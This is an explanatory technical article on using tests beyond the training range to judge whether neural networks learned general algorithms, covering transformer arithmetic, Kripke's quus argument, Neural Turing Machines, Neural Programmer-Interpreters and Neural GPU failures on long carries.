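# Extrapolation beyond the training range as evidence that a neural network learned a general algorithm

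## What a test beyond the training range can show

A neural network learns a task from examples. Training gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers its behavior depends on, until its outputs match the correct answers. No programmer writes the rules of the task into the network, so its developers end up with a working system but no description of how it works. They can learn more by testing it on problems that are longer, larger or structured differently from any in its training data. Researchers call success on such problems extrapolation. Many take it as a sign that the network has learned the general procedure for the task, and take failure as a sign that it has learned only rules of thumb.

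Addition is the usual example. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add numbers with up to 20 digits, then tested them on numbers with up to 100. The best networks got up to 99% of the 100-digit sums completely right. Memorized sums cannot explain this result, because no training problem came near 100 digits, but the school method of adding column by column and carrying would. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) write in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that training on 10-digit addition and testing on 20 digits indicates whether a model "has learned the correct underlying algorithm."

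### Algorithms, heuristics and held-out accuracy

A general algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input, whatever its size. Zhou and colleagues give one for counting from a number a up to a number b. Each step depends on the last number written. If there is none yet, the procedure writes a; if that number equals b, it stops; otherwise it writes the next number. These steps don't depend on how far apart a and b are, so a network that carries them out on short ranges will also carry them out on long ones.

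A heuristic gives the right answer only on some inputs, usually those common in training. For example, an adder might work column by column but lose any carry that has to travel more than 20 columns. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, point out that in random binary numbers a carry travels k places with probability 2^−k, which for 20 places is about one in a million. This adder would therefore almost certainly get all of a thousand random 30-bit sums right.

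The ordinary way of evaluating a network cannot show whether it learned a general algorithm. Developers hold back some examples from training and measure accuracy on those, but these examples come from the training distribution, with the same lengths, values and structure. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees only for such inputs. If training stops at length 16, the guarantees do not cover a test at length 100, as *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Within the training range, a good heuristic and a general algorithm both score close to 100%. The problem also arises in practice. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned different solutions to the same task.

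### What a test can change, and how researchers score it

Testers most often make the problem longer by adding digits, list items or steps. They can also use larger numbers without changing the form of the problem, such as by replacing the 16 eggs in a word problem with 347 ceramic blanks. Larger numbers are also longer inputs for a network that reads them digit by digit, but not for one that receives each number as a single value. Another option is to combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, such as mixing addition and multiplication in one expression after training on each separately. Finally, a test can keep the size fixed and change the structure, as with a 20-digit sum in which one carry runs through every column. Success on one kind of change does not guarantee success on another. Price and colleagues found networks that passed on random 100-digit sums but failed on sums with long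 carries.

Most studies score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol in it is correct. This suits algorithms, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, but it also makes accuracy fall as answers get longer, even if the network's procedure and its accuracy on each digit stay the same. For example, a hypothetical network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get 82% of 20-digit answers entirely right but only 37% of 100-digit answers. A slow decline in exact-match accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped applying the rule it learned.

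Results also depend on the random seed, the number that sets a training run's initial weights and the order of its data. McLeish and colleagues report the mean of three runs rather than the best of many. The best result from ten runs would show that training can produce a network that passes the test, but it would be very little evidence of what a typical run learns.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

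Most of the experiments use recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network processes its input one item at a time and updates a stored state with the same weights at each step, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the input. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position receives information from other positions through attention, a weighted average whose weights are positive and sum to one. Because an average ignores order, most transformers also receive a position code, which marks where each symbol is in the input.

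Recurrent networks and transformers can both run on inputs longer than any in training. A recurrent network handles each additional symbol by applying the same update once more. Zhou and colleagues observe that something similar holds for transformers, because a fixed set of weights, position codes aside, defines an output for an input of any length. If that output is right at every length, the network extrapolates. A transformer's fixed number of layers rules out an internal loop that runs as long as the problem needs, but the transformer writes its answer one symbol at a time and runs again for each symbol, which provides an external loop.

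Extrapolation to longer inputs often fails because of position codes. If a network learns a separate code for each position and no training input has more than 40 symbols, the code for position 45 is still at its random starting value at test time. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports that even with many special formats and position codes, transformers reach about two to seven times the training length on arithmetic, and exact-match accuracy falls quickly as inputs get longer.

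### Two probabilities

How much a test result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the network is to pass if it has learned a general algorithm and how likely it is to pass if it has learned heuristics. A pass is stronger evidence for the algorithm when the first probability is higher relative to the second.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say that before the test the chance that the network has learned a general algorithm is 0.30. Networks with the algorithm pass 60% of the time (some stumble over position codes or rounding), and networks with heuristics pass 5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of an algorithm after a pass:

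0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 0.84

After a failure, the same calculation with the failure rates, 0.40 and 0.95, gives 0.12 / 0.785, or about 0.15. A pass and a failure therefore both change the estimate from the starting chance of 0.30. The table shows the effect of changing one pass rate while the starting chance stays the same.

| Invented situation | Pass rate with an algorithm | Pass rate with heuristics | Chance of an algorithm after a pass | Chance after a failure |
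|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test separates the two well | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Architecture breaks down on long inputs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Heuristics pass as often as the algorithm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the architecture hinders extrapolation, nearly every network fails the test whatever it has learned, so failure is only weak evidence that a network did not learn a general algorithm. Success is not evidence that it did if heuristics are good enough to pass, however long the test inputs are.

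Nobody knows these rates exactly for a real network, but researchers can often estimate them roughly. The pass rate for a suspected heuristic is easier to estimate, because they can write the heuristic down and score it. By the formula of Price and colleagues, the adder that loses carries after 20 columns fails on fewer than one in 10,000 random 100-bit sums, so testing on random long sums puts it in the bottom row of the table. Sums with deliberately long carries put it near the top. To estimate the algorithm's pass rate, researchers need to establish whether the architecture can run the procedure at the test length at all, which they can settle by proof for some tasks. The starting chance depends partly on the training data. Zhou and colleagues expect transformers to extrapolate only if no shorter program fits the training range and fails outside it.

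### Kripke's "quus"

A network might add perfectly up to 150 digits and fail on longer numbers. It would pass any 100-digit test without having learned a general algorithm. Grouping everything short of an algorithm under "heuristics" makes this case easy to miss.

Philosophers have argued over this sort of case since Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus," a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. The suggestion is absurd, but it fits every sum she had done before. Her dispositions, meaning the answers she would give if asked, don't rule it out, because the skeptic can move the boundary beyond the largest numbers she could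 ever handle. Kripke also rejects the replies that she is a machine whose operations embody addition and that addition is the simpler hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to neural networks. The training data correspond to the person's past sums. A test outside the training range adds more sums, but the list is still finite, so on their view success there does not by itself establish that the model has acquired the rule.

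This is logically correct, but it is too broad to guide testing, because it applies equally to a person, a pocket calculator or any experiment. Kripke's skeptic was also asking a different question. He grants complete knowledge of the person's mind and behavior and asks what makes it the case that she meant addition. Someone testing a network already knows which function is wanted and needs to find out whether the network computes it. The two probabilities are enough for that purpose. A quus-like rule that departs from the wanted function only beyond the tested range is certain to pass, so a pass can never count against it, and whether it matters depends on how likely it was before the test.

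The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding is a more natural way of going on than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standard objection, that people know what they mean without inferring it from simplicity. The objection does not apply to someone testing a network from outside, who has to infer which rule it follows. The tester still has to decide what counts as simple, which is hard because training does not favor the rules that people find natural. Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data, with length measured in a language built from a transformer's own operations. By that measure, a rule that changes at a boundary can be short. If a network has a separate learned code for each position, a boundary at the end of the training range adds nothing to the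 program's length.

In some cases, a function's behavior on short lists mathematically determines its behavior on long ones. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which this holds. Suppose a list-reversal function has two properties: changing the values of the items does not affect how it arranges them, and deleting an item before reversing gives the same result as deleting it afterward. A single example, [2, 3] becoming [3, 2], then determines its output for every list. For instance, deleting the 4 from [2, 4, 3] leaves [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2], so 3 must precede 2 in the full answer. Deleting the 3 likewise shows that 4 precedes 2, and deleting the 2 shows that 3 precedes 4, so the answer must be [3, 4, 2]. This reasoning requires the two properties to hold for all lists, and Lewis and colleagues concede that a skeptic can raise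 the same doubt about them. For a trained network, the assumption has to be supported by evidence about how the network is built or what happens inside it, since more test items cannot support it.

### Competence and performance

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Someone who writes 124 for 68 + 57 may have made a slip while adding, or may have correctly followed some other rule. Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it (Chomsky, *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, 1965). The phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" obeys the rules of English, but most people stumble over it, which Chomsky attributes to limits of memory. Speakers apply the same rules without trouble in shorter sentences.

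Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. A system can behave correctly for the wrong reasons, or it can have a real capacity that some peripheral limit keeps it from showing. Babies, for example, drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, even though they know something about gravity. When psychologists show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface.

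Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, could get right answers without following a given rule and could write a correct formula but fail to apply it. They gave the model a step-by-step rule for addition and asked it to write out every step. On 100 five-digit problems it produced 90 correct sums, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of steps, so most of the right answers did not come from following the rule as written. The test doesn't show how the model got those answers, since its written steps need not match its internal computation. In a separate test on word problems, the model wrote the correct formula for 191 of them. It then applied its formula correctly to new quantities in 181 cases when the numbers were of ordinary size, but in only 90 when they were much larger or more awkward.

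Any failure could be excused as a "performance limit". Firestone's remedy, borrowed from developmental psychology, is to identify the limit, remove it or allow for it, and test again. McLeish and colleagues did roughly this for addition. They suspected that transformers were not tracking each digit's position accurately, gave them a better position code, and got the 100-digit results. But they had to train new networks, so their success shows that the old position code was an obstacle to learning or using a procedure that extends to longer numbers, not that the earlier networks had already learned that procedure.

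Barman and colleagues propose looking at how accuracy falls beyond the training range. They argue that a model that follows a rule but has limited memory or precision should get worse gradually, whereas a sudden collapse just past the training range suggests that the model relied on patterns specific to that range. Gradual decline does fit exact-match scoring, which requires every token to be correct, so even a small error rate per token lowers accuracy as answers get longer. A sudden collapse is harder to interpret, because untrained position codes would also cause one at the same point.

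Failures that remain after such allowances deserve more weight. Firestone's example is a set of nine image-recognition networks that Kim and colleagues trained in 2018 to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one version of the task, which people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million examples. Blurred vision did not explain the failure, the pictures were plain, and there were only two possible answers.

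## Copying and sorting with early program-learning networks

Around 2014, several research groups began training neural networks to carry out small programs, such as copying or sorting a list. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) calls this program induction, in which the network learns to mimic a program without writing it out. To test what a network had learned, researchers gave it longer inputs than it had seen in training, which are easy to generate and have known answers. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) wanted networks to learn their own short programs for these tasks, and expected such programs to keep working far outside the training range. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) reports that performance on larger or more complex inputs was by then the only measure in use.

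### The Neural Turing Machine

A plain recurrent network keeps everything it remembers in a state of fixed size. The Neural Turing Machine adds a separate memory. Its controller is an ordinary neural network, and its memory is a table, which in the copying experiments had 128 locations of 20 numbers each. At every step the controller takes in an input, reads from the memory, writes to it and produces an output.

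A digital computer reads one location at a time. Training a network requires that small changes in the weights cause small changes in the output, so the Neural Turing Machine reads from all locations at once, to different degrees. A read weighting gives each location i a weight w(i). The weights are never negative and sum to one, as in attention, and the controller receives the weighted average of the contents M(i):

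r = w(1)·M(1) + w(2)·M(2) + … + w(N)·M(N)

If one location has all the weight, reading is an exact lookup. Writing uses its own weighting. It first erases some of each location's old content and then adds some of a new vector, both in proportion to the location's weight.

The controller can choose a weighting by content, favoring locations that resemble a search vector, or by position, shifting the previous step's weighting along the memory. Shifting blurs the weighting. If a shift puts 0.8 of the weight on the intended location and 0.1 on each neighbor, only 0.66 is on the right location after a second shift. The Neural Turing Machine corrects this by raising the weights to a power and rescaling them. Squaring, for example, raises 0.8 to about 0.97. Shifts matter for extrapolation because moving one place along is the same operation at location 105 as at location 5.

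### Copying beyond 20 items

In the copy task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and an end marker, then had to output the sequence without further input. Training sequences had 1 to 20 vectors. For comparison, Graves and colleagues also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps. The LSTM had about 1.35 million weights, compared with about 17,000 for the smallest Neural Turing Machine.

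The LSTM copied sequences of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but failed on longer ones, getting fewer of the opening vectors right as length increased. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 it got a few more bits wrong and output one vector twice, which made every later vector one place late. This copy is wrong by exact match, although it looks like the output of a copying procedure that repeated one step.

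The memory gives better evidence of that procedure than the output does. While the input arrived, the write weighting rested almost entirely on one location and moved one place along for each vector. During output, the read weighting went through the same locations in the same order, and the vectors it retrieved matched those written there. Graves and colleagues summarized this as a loop:

1. Go to a start location.
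2. Until the end marker arrives, write each vector to the current location and move one place along.
3. Go back to the start location.
4. Read a vector, output it, move one place along, and repeat.

None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. With this loop, copying should break down after 128 vectors, when the memory is full and further writes wrap around and overwrite the earliest entries. Graves and colleagues report this limit.

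Testers can remove this limit without retraining, because the number of weights does not depend on the number of memory locations. Jayram, Kornuta and colleagues (2018), in *Using Multi-task and Transfer Learning to Solve Working Memory Tasks*, again trained on sequences of up to 20 vectors, then tested on sequences of 1,000 with a memory of 1,024 locations. The Neural Turing Machine scored 100%, and an LSTM scored about 50%, no better than guessing. This is stronger evidence than McLeish and colleagues' 100-digit sums gave about their earlier networks, because the trained weights stayed the same and only the memory grew.

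A heuristic is unlikely to explain the result. Price and colleagues exposed errors in the Neural GPU, another network of the period, by testing it on sums with long carries, which almost never occur in random sums. Copying random bits has no such rare hard case, and no shortcut can guess 8,000 of them. The LSTM's failure is weaker evidence of what it learned. Jayram and colleagues expected it to fail because its state would have to grow with the sequence it stores. Limited memory is a better explanation for the failure at 1,000 vectors than at 30, since 30 vectors hold only 50% more bits than the longest training sequences.

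Networks that copied or reversed shorter sequences accurately did not always do as well on longer ones. The Differentiable Neural Computer, a successor to the Neural Turing Machine, could copy 100 vectors but scored only 66% at 1,000. A network that Jayram and colleagues designed and trained to output sequences in reverse was perfect up to 500 vectors but fell to 92% at 1,000. They also found that orderly memory use can hide inconsistent encoding. Another of their networks copied 1,000 vectors perfectly and wrote each to its own location, but when they fed it the same vector repeatedly, the stored versions differed slightly because each also depended on earlier inputs. This did not impair copying, but when they kept the memory-writing part fixed and trained a new part to read the sequence backward, the result was no better than chance.

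### How typical the result was

For each task, Jayram and colleagues trained ten networks of each standard type and tested only the one that learned fastest, so their scores are not those of a typical run. On another of their tasks, deciding whether two sequences were equal, only one of the ten Neural Turing Machines succeeded.

Graves and colleagues published no code. Collier and Beel (2018) report in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* that many public versions by other programmers failed to replicate the results, some because training broke down. In their own tests, with ten runs per setting, networks whose memory began with small constant values typically learned to copy, while those that began with random values typically did not learn in the time allowed. Five of the seven public versions used random values. The tests covered only lengths within the training range, so they measure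 whether training works but not whether the networks extrapolate.

When training succeeded, the network could copy more accurately than in the original experiment. Aleš (2018), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, retrained the original design and tested it on 10,000 random sequences of 120 vectors. Only 36 copies contained an error, each a single wrong bit. The duplicated vector in the 2014 experiment was therefore a fault of that particular network, not of the design.

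### Repeating a sequence the right number of times

The repeat-copy task adds a number to the input, and the network must output the sequence that many times, followed by an end marker. Graves and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 10 vectors with up to 10 repetitions, and both the LSTM and the Neural Turing Machine learned this perfectly. They then doubled the sequence length and the number of repetitions separately, and the LSTM failed both tests.

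The Neural Turing Machine handled the longer sequences almost perfectly. With more repetitions it kept copying fairly accurately, but after the eleventh it produced the end marker after every copy. The network received the repetition count as a single number, rescaled to suit the training range, and Graves and colleagues suspect that this format does not extend to larger counts. Copying and stopping therefore need to be judged separately when assessing whether the network learned the algorithm, since its copying loop extended to new lengths but its stopping rule failed at new counts.

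Aleš's retrained network had a stranger pattern of errors. Out of 10,000 trials for each combination, it made at least one mistake in 78 trials with 20 vectors and 10 repetitions, 104 with 20 vectors and 20 repetitions, and 4,418 with 10 vectors and 20 repetitions. At 20 repetitions, the shorter sequence was much harder for it than the longer one, so testing only the largest combination would have made the network look far more reliable than it was.

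Graves and colleagues also trained networks to sort vectors by a priority value, but they always gave the networks 20 vectors and asked for the 16 with the highest priority, so the sorting result involves no extrapolation in length. Memory use again suggested the network's method, which seemed to be writing each vector to a location roughly proportional to its priority and then reading the locations in order. If the network did only this, it would have had trouble with priorities that were close together.

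### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network to sort using much richer data than the inputs and correct outputs used to train the Neural Turing Machine. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter learns from execution traces, which record every step of a program: which subprogram runs next, with which arguments, and when it finishes.

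The system's core is an LSTM. It receives a code for the current program, the program's arguments and the symbols at a few pointers on a scratch pad. It outputs the next subprogram to call, that subprogram's arguments and the probability that the current program is finished. When one program calls another, the system saves the caller's state on a stack, resets the core's state to zero and starts the new program. It restores the caller's state when the new program ends. The lowest-level program moves a pointer or changes a symbol on the pad.

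Reed and de Freitas taught the Neural Programmer-Interpreter bubble sort, which sweeps through a list comparing neighbors, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats until the list is sorted. They used 64 traces for each length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in all. The network sorted lists of up to 60 digits, while an LSTM without subprograms failed beyond 25 digits. At 60 and above, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter's sweeps took the wrong number of steps, which Reed and de Freitas attribute to difficulty with counting. As in repeat-copy, the network had trouble stopping at the right point, even though the scratch pad included a signal marking the end of the list.

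The network did better on addition. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it was right at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits. Two ordinary LSTMs trained on the same task show how much such results depend on how the task is set up. Both received the two numbers lined up column by column, from the last digit to the first. One had to read both numbers completely before answering, and it barely got beyond 5 digits. The other wrote each digit of the answer as soon as its column arrived, and it worked up to just over 2,000 digits. Adding this way requires remembering only the carry, so the first LSTM's failure is weak evidence about whether LSTMs can learn to add.

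### Recursive traces and a proof for every length

Cai and colleagues suspected that the Neural Programmer-Interpreter failed on long lists because its core had come to depend on the length of the training problems. In the original traces, the main addition program repeatedly adds a column and shifts the pointers left, and the core's state carries over from each column to the next. After 1,000 columns, the state may be unlike any that occurred in training or in shorter tests.

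To fix this, they changed the traces but not the network's design. In the new traces, the addition program handles one column, shifts the pointers and then calls itself to do the rest, which makes it recursive. Each call resets the core's state, so the core starts each column with no record of how many came before.

To add 109 and 101, the first call reads 9 and 1, writes 0, marks a carry in the next column, moves the pointers left and calls the addition program again. The second call reads 0, 0 and the carry and writes 1, and the third reads 1 and 1 and writes 2. Each then moves the pointers left and calls the program again. The fourth call finds a blank column and stops, leaving 210. A 3,000-digit sum would take more calls, but of the same kinds.

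A recursive program has base cases, which it solves directly, and reduction rules, which turn every other case into a smaller one. For addition, the base case is a blank column, and the reduction rule handles one column and passes on the rest. The proof of correctness uses this structure.

1. Each call starts from the same state, so the core's outputs during the call depend only on the inputs it receives within that call.
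2. A call takes a fixed number of steps and involves at most two adjacent columns. Two columns contain four digits, and a carry may or may not arrive from the right, so there are roughly 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 situations. Let V be the set of all input sequences that can arise within a call.
3. For every sequence i in V, the testers compare the network's next step M(i) with the correct program's next step P(i). If M(i) = P(i) throughout V, the network handles every possible call correctly.
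4. Now take a sum with n columns. The first call writes the right digit and carry and leaves a sum with n − 1 columns, whose calls are also in V. Repeating the argument n times leads to the blank column, where the program stops. The answer is therefore right for every n.

Cai and colleagues found 20,181 sums that together produce every sequence in V, assuming the two numbers have equal length and no leading zeros. Their network produced the correct trace on all of them. These tests exclude a quus-like rule that changes at some greater length, because the reset prevents the length of the sum from affecting any call.

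The proofs covered four tasks, including topological sort, which lists the points of a directed graph so that every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one. The table gives results on random problems for the recursive and looping versions, which were trained on traces of the same problems.

| Task | Training traces | Looping version | Recursive version | Inputs checked for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
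| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | Right at all lengths tried, up to 5,000 digits | Right at all lengths tried, up to 5,000 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort (modified) | 3, lengths 6 and 7 | 87% at length 7, 7% at length 8, 0% from length 9 | 100% at all lengths tried, up to 70 | One list of 10 |
| Topological sort | 6, graphs of 5 and 7 points | Right on all graphs tried, up to 120 points | Right on all graphs tried, up to 120 points | 73 graphs |
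| Quicksort | 4, length 5 | 100% at length 7, 30% at length 20, 0% at length 70 | 100% at all lengths tried, up to 70 | One list of 10 |

The looping bubble sorter collapsed one step beyond its longest training list. The likely cause is dependence on length, since the network has no position codes that training could have missed and the recursive version succeeded with the same design.

For addition and topological sort, the length tests showed no difference between the recursive and looping versions, but tests with smaller training sets did. After training on only five one-digit sums, the recursive version could solve long problems made of those same columns, and the looping version could not. This shows that training on looping traces can produce a network that depends on length, although it does not show that the looping adder trained on 200 traces was wrong on any input. A pass at 5,000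 digits cannot rule out that a particular network depends on length beyond that point.

A single list of ten numbers can be enough for a sorting proof. In quicksort, the core receives the result of each comparison, not the numbers themselves, so few distinct situations can arise, and one well-chosen list produces them all. The original bubble sorter did receive the numbers, but Cai and colleagues replaced them with comparison results in the version they verified because the full set of situations was otherwise too hard to construct. An earlier form of quicksort extrapolated just as well in practice but was too complicated to verify. The proofs also depend on people having worked out V correctly, and on ordinary code that moves the pointers and makes the comparisons.

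### What the traces supplied

The network did generalize in these experiments. Two hundred traces of short sums cannot contain all the situations in the 20,181 test sums, and the core still chose the right step in every one. But it did not have to work out that addition goes column by column, that a carry moves left, or that the program should call itself, because all of this was in the traces. The proof establishes that the network executes the school method at every length, but it is not evidence that a network can discover the method from sums and their answers.

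The Neural Turing Machine's copying loop is better evidence that a network discovered an algorithm, because the network was trained only on sequences to copy. But Graves and colleagues had built in the operation of shifting along the memory, which they found essential for some forms of generalization. They also had no proof that the loop would work at every length.

Traces are available only to someone who already has a suitable program. Kant calls this a significant hurdle for finding programs for tasks that people don't know how to do efficiently. Training on traces also dictates which method the network learns. A network trained only on sorted lists could learn any of many procedures, and transformers that later researchers trained to sort did learn different ones. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) replaced the traces with a specification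 of each program and a test of whether it had finished correctly. This is weaker supervision, though people still have to decide what the subprograms should accomplish.

Most later guarantees have also required training on an algorithm's individual steps. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021) states that neural networks cannot offer an algorithm's guarantees even for sorting. This holds for ordinary training, but the verified quicksort of 2017 is an exception. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis proved in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) that a large enough collection of extremely wide two-layer networks can, with high probability, learn to add binary numbers of a given length exactly. Forty training examples are enough for 10-bit numbers, which form about a million possible pairs, but each example is a rule for one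 small step of the algorithm. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends this approach to graphs, again with step-by-step instructions that the researchers wrote.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks both with and without such help. They restricted a graph network to a finite set of internal states so that they could check every possible transition, much as Cai and colleagues checked every call. They first trained networks on each step of six graph algorithms, using graphs of at most 16 points. These networks were perfect on graphs of 1,600 points, and the check guaranteed correctness at any size. They then trained networks without step-by-step supervision on breadth-first search, which explores a graph in layers of increasing distance from a starting point. None of these networks was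 perfect even on the validation graphs. The best ones tended to use their k states to label the first k layers, and they made errors on points farther away.

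## Long arithmetic with the Neural GPU

The adder that Cai and colleagues verified learned from traces of the school method. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) instead trained their network design, the Neural GPU, to add and multiply from problems and answers alone. They trained it on numbers of up to 20 bits, and the best networks made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to about 2,000 bits. A year later, Price and colleagues found that networks of this design failed on some kinds of problems that random tests almost never include.

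### Computation that grows with the square of the length

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the numbers' length. A plain recurrent network does a fixed amount of work per symbol, so its total work grows only in proportion to the length. It therefore cannot carry out long multiplication on long inputs, however it is trained.

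The Neural GPU holds its whole input in a grid of cells. For an input of n symbols, the grid is n cells long and four wide, and each cell stores 24 numbers. The symbols start in the first column, and the other cells start at zero. A convolutional layer updates every cell from the three-by-three block around it, using the same weights everywhere. Each round applies two such layers, and after n rounds the network reads the answer from the first column. Because the network runs n rounds over 4n cells, the amount of computation is proportional to n². Adding two 2,000-bit numbers (4,001 symbols with the plus sign) therefore takes about 9,500 times as much computation as adding two 20-bit numbers (41 symbols), though the network uses the same set of about 30,000 weights for both.

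Each update mixes a cell's old content with a newly computed candidate:

new content = u × old content + (1 − u) × candidate

The network computes a separate gate u, a number from 0 to 1, for each stored value. When u is 1, that value does not change.

Information moves only one cell per layer. Kaiser and Sutskever wrote the two numbers one after the other, so the network has to bring matching bits together across half the input before it can add them. For an input of length n, the network runs n rounds of two layers, enough for a signal to travel the length of the grid twice. The design also resembles a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that each update from their neighbors. Kaiser and Sutskever note that such automata can multiply two numbers of equal length in a number of steps proportional to that length. Too little computation is therefore unlikely to explain a failure on long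 numbers.

### Results up to 2,000 bits

For comparison, Kaiser and Sutskever trained two other models, an LSTM with attention and a recurrent network that stores information on a stack. The table shows exact-match accuracy on binary addition after training on up to 20 bits.

| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
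| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU again scored 100% on multiplication at every length tested. The LSTM scored 0% even at 20 bits, so it had not learned the training problems, and its score on longer ones can't be used to judge extrapolation.

These are the best results from 729 training runs, which differed in random seed and in six training settings. Many of the networks worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but only a few reached 2,000 bits without errors. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports how many runs succeeded on binary multiplication, with networks again trained at length 20 but now tested at length 200. Out of 7,290 runs, 28 had an error rate below 1%. Adding random noise to the training updates raised this number to 58, which is still fewer than one run in a hundred.

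### Long carries and leading zeros

Price and colleagues first got the Neural GPU to learn long multiplication in decimal, which Kaiser and Sutskever had not managed. They did this by training larger networks on binary numbers, then on base 4 and finally on decimal. Some of these networks got more than 99% of random 100-digit products completely right.

They then tried problems that a random generator would hardly ever produce, such as adding 1 to a number made entirely of nines, which sends a carry through every column. Networks that got more than 99% of much longer random sums right typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 columns in binary. In decimal, most stopped working reliably beyond 6 columns.

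The networks also had trouble with long carries in multiplication, and with small numbers padded with leading zeros. A network could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One randomly chosen network failed on 38 of the 100 possible products of two single digits padded this way. The padding does not change the product, and random tests would almost never include it, because a random 100-digit number has 99 leading zeros about once in 10^99 draws.

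Networks trained from different seeds failed on different zero-padded products, so averaging the outputs of several networks removed these errors. Averaging did not help with long carries, where all the networks failed. Kaiser and Sutskever had found that averaging five networks almost always gave perfect generalization on binary tasks. This is weaker evidence of a general algorithm than it seems when the test problems are random, because averaging removes errors specific to one network but not errors they all share.

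Price and colleagues also added sums with long carries to the training data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel further than that. The extra training helped only up to that length. The retrained networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30.

### Why random sums miss the fault

In random binary numbers, a carry has only a 2^−20 chance of passing through 20 further columns, but a long sum gives it many places to start. Each column starts one with probability 1/4, when both of its bits are 1. In a 100-bit sum, 80 columns have at least 20 columns beyond them, so the expected number of such carries per sum is

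80 × 1/4 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.000019

or about one in every 50,000 sums. A test of 1,000 random sums would have about a 2% chance of including even one such carry, and a test of 10,000 about a 17% chance.

Making the numbers longer helps only slowly.

| Bits per number | Random sums with a carry through 20 or more further columns | Random sums needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 420,000 | 1.3 million |
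| 100 | 1 in 52,000 | 157,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 6,300 |

At 2,000 bits, a hundred times the training length, an adder that lost all of these carries would still get 99.95% of random sums right, because long carries are rare. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann showed in 1946 that the longest carry in a random n-bit sum averages at most about log2 n columns, as Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues recount in *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*. That is about 7 columns for 100 bits and 11 for 2,000. The average would not reach 20 until the numbers had around a million bits.

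Long carries are even rarer in decimal addition, because a carry passes through a column only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that carry cascades in random 50-digit sums are at most four digits long with 99.8% probability.

A random 100-digit sum is out-of-distribution in length, with far more columns than any training sum, but almost any short stretch of it looks like part of a training sum. A network can therefore pass by applying what it learned about short stretches in more places. This is still extrapolation, and the LSTM in the same experiment could not do it. But it leaves long carries untested, through which a digit at one end of the number can affect a digit at the other.

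The same calculation suggests that the decimal limit came from the training data, because the networks stopped being reliable at about the carry length where random training examples run out. Among a million random 20-digit sums, about six contain a carry that passes through six or more further columns, and on average fewer than one contains a carry that passes through seven.

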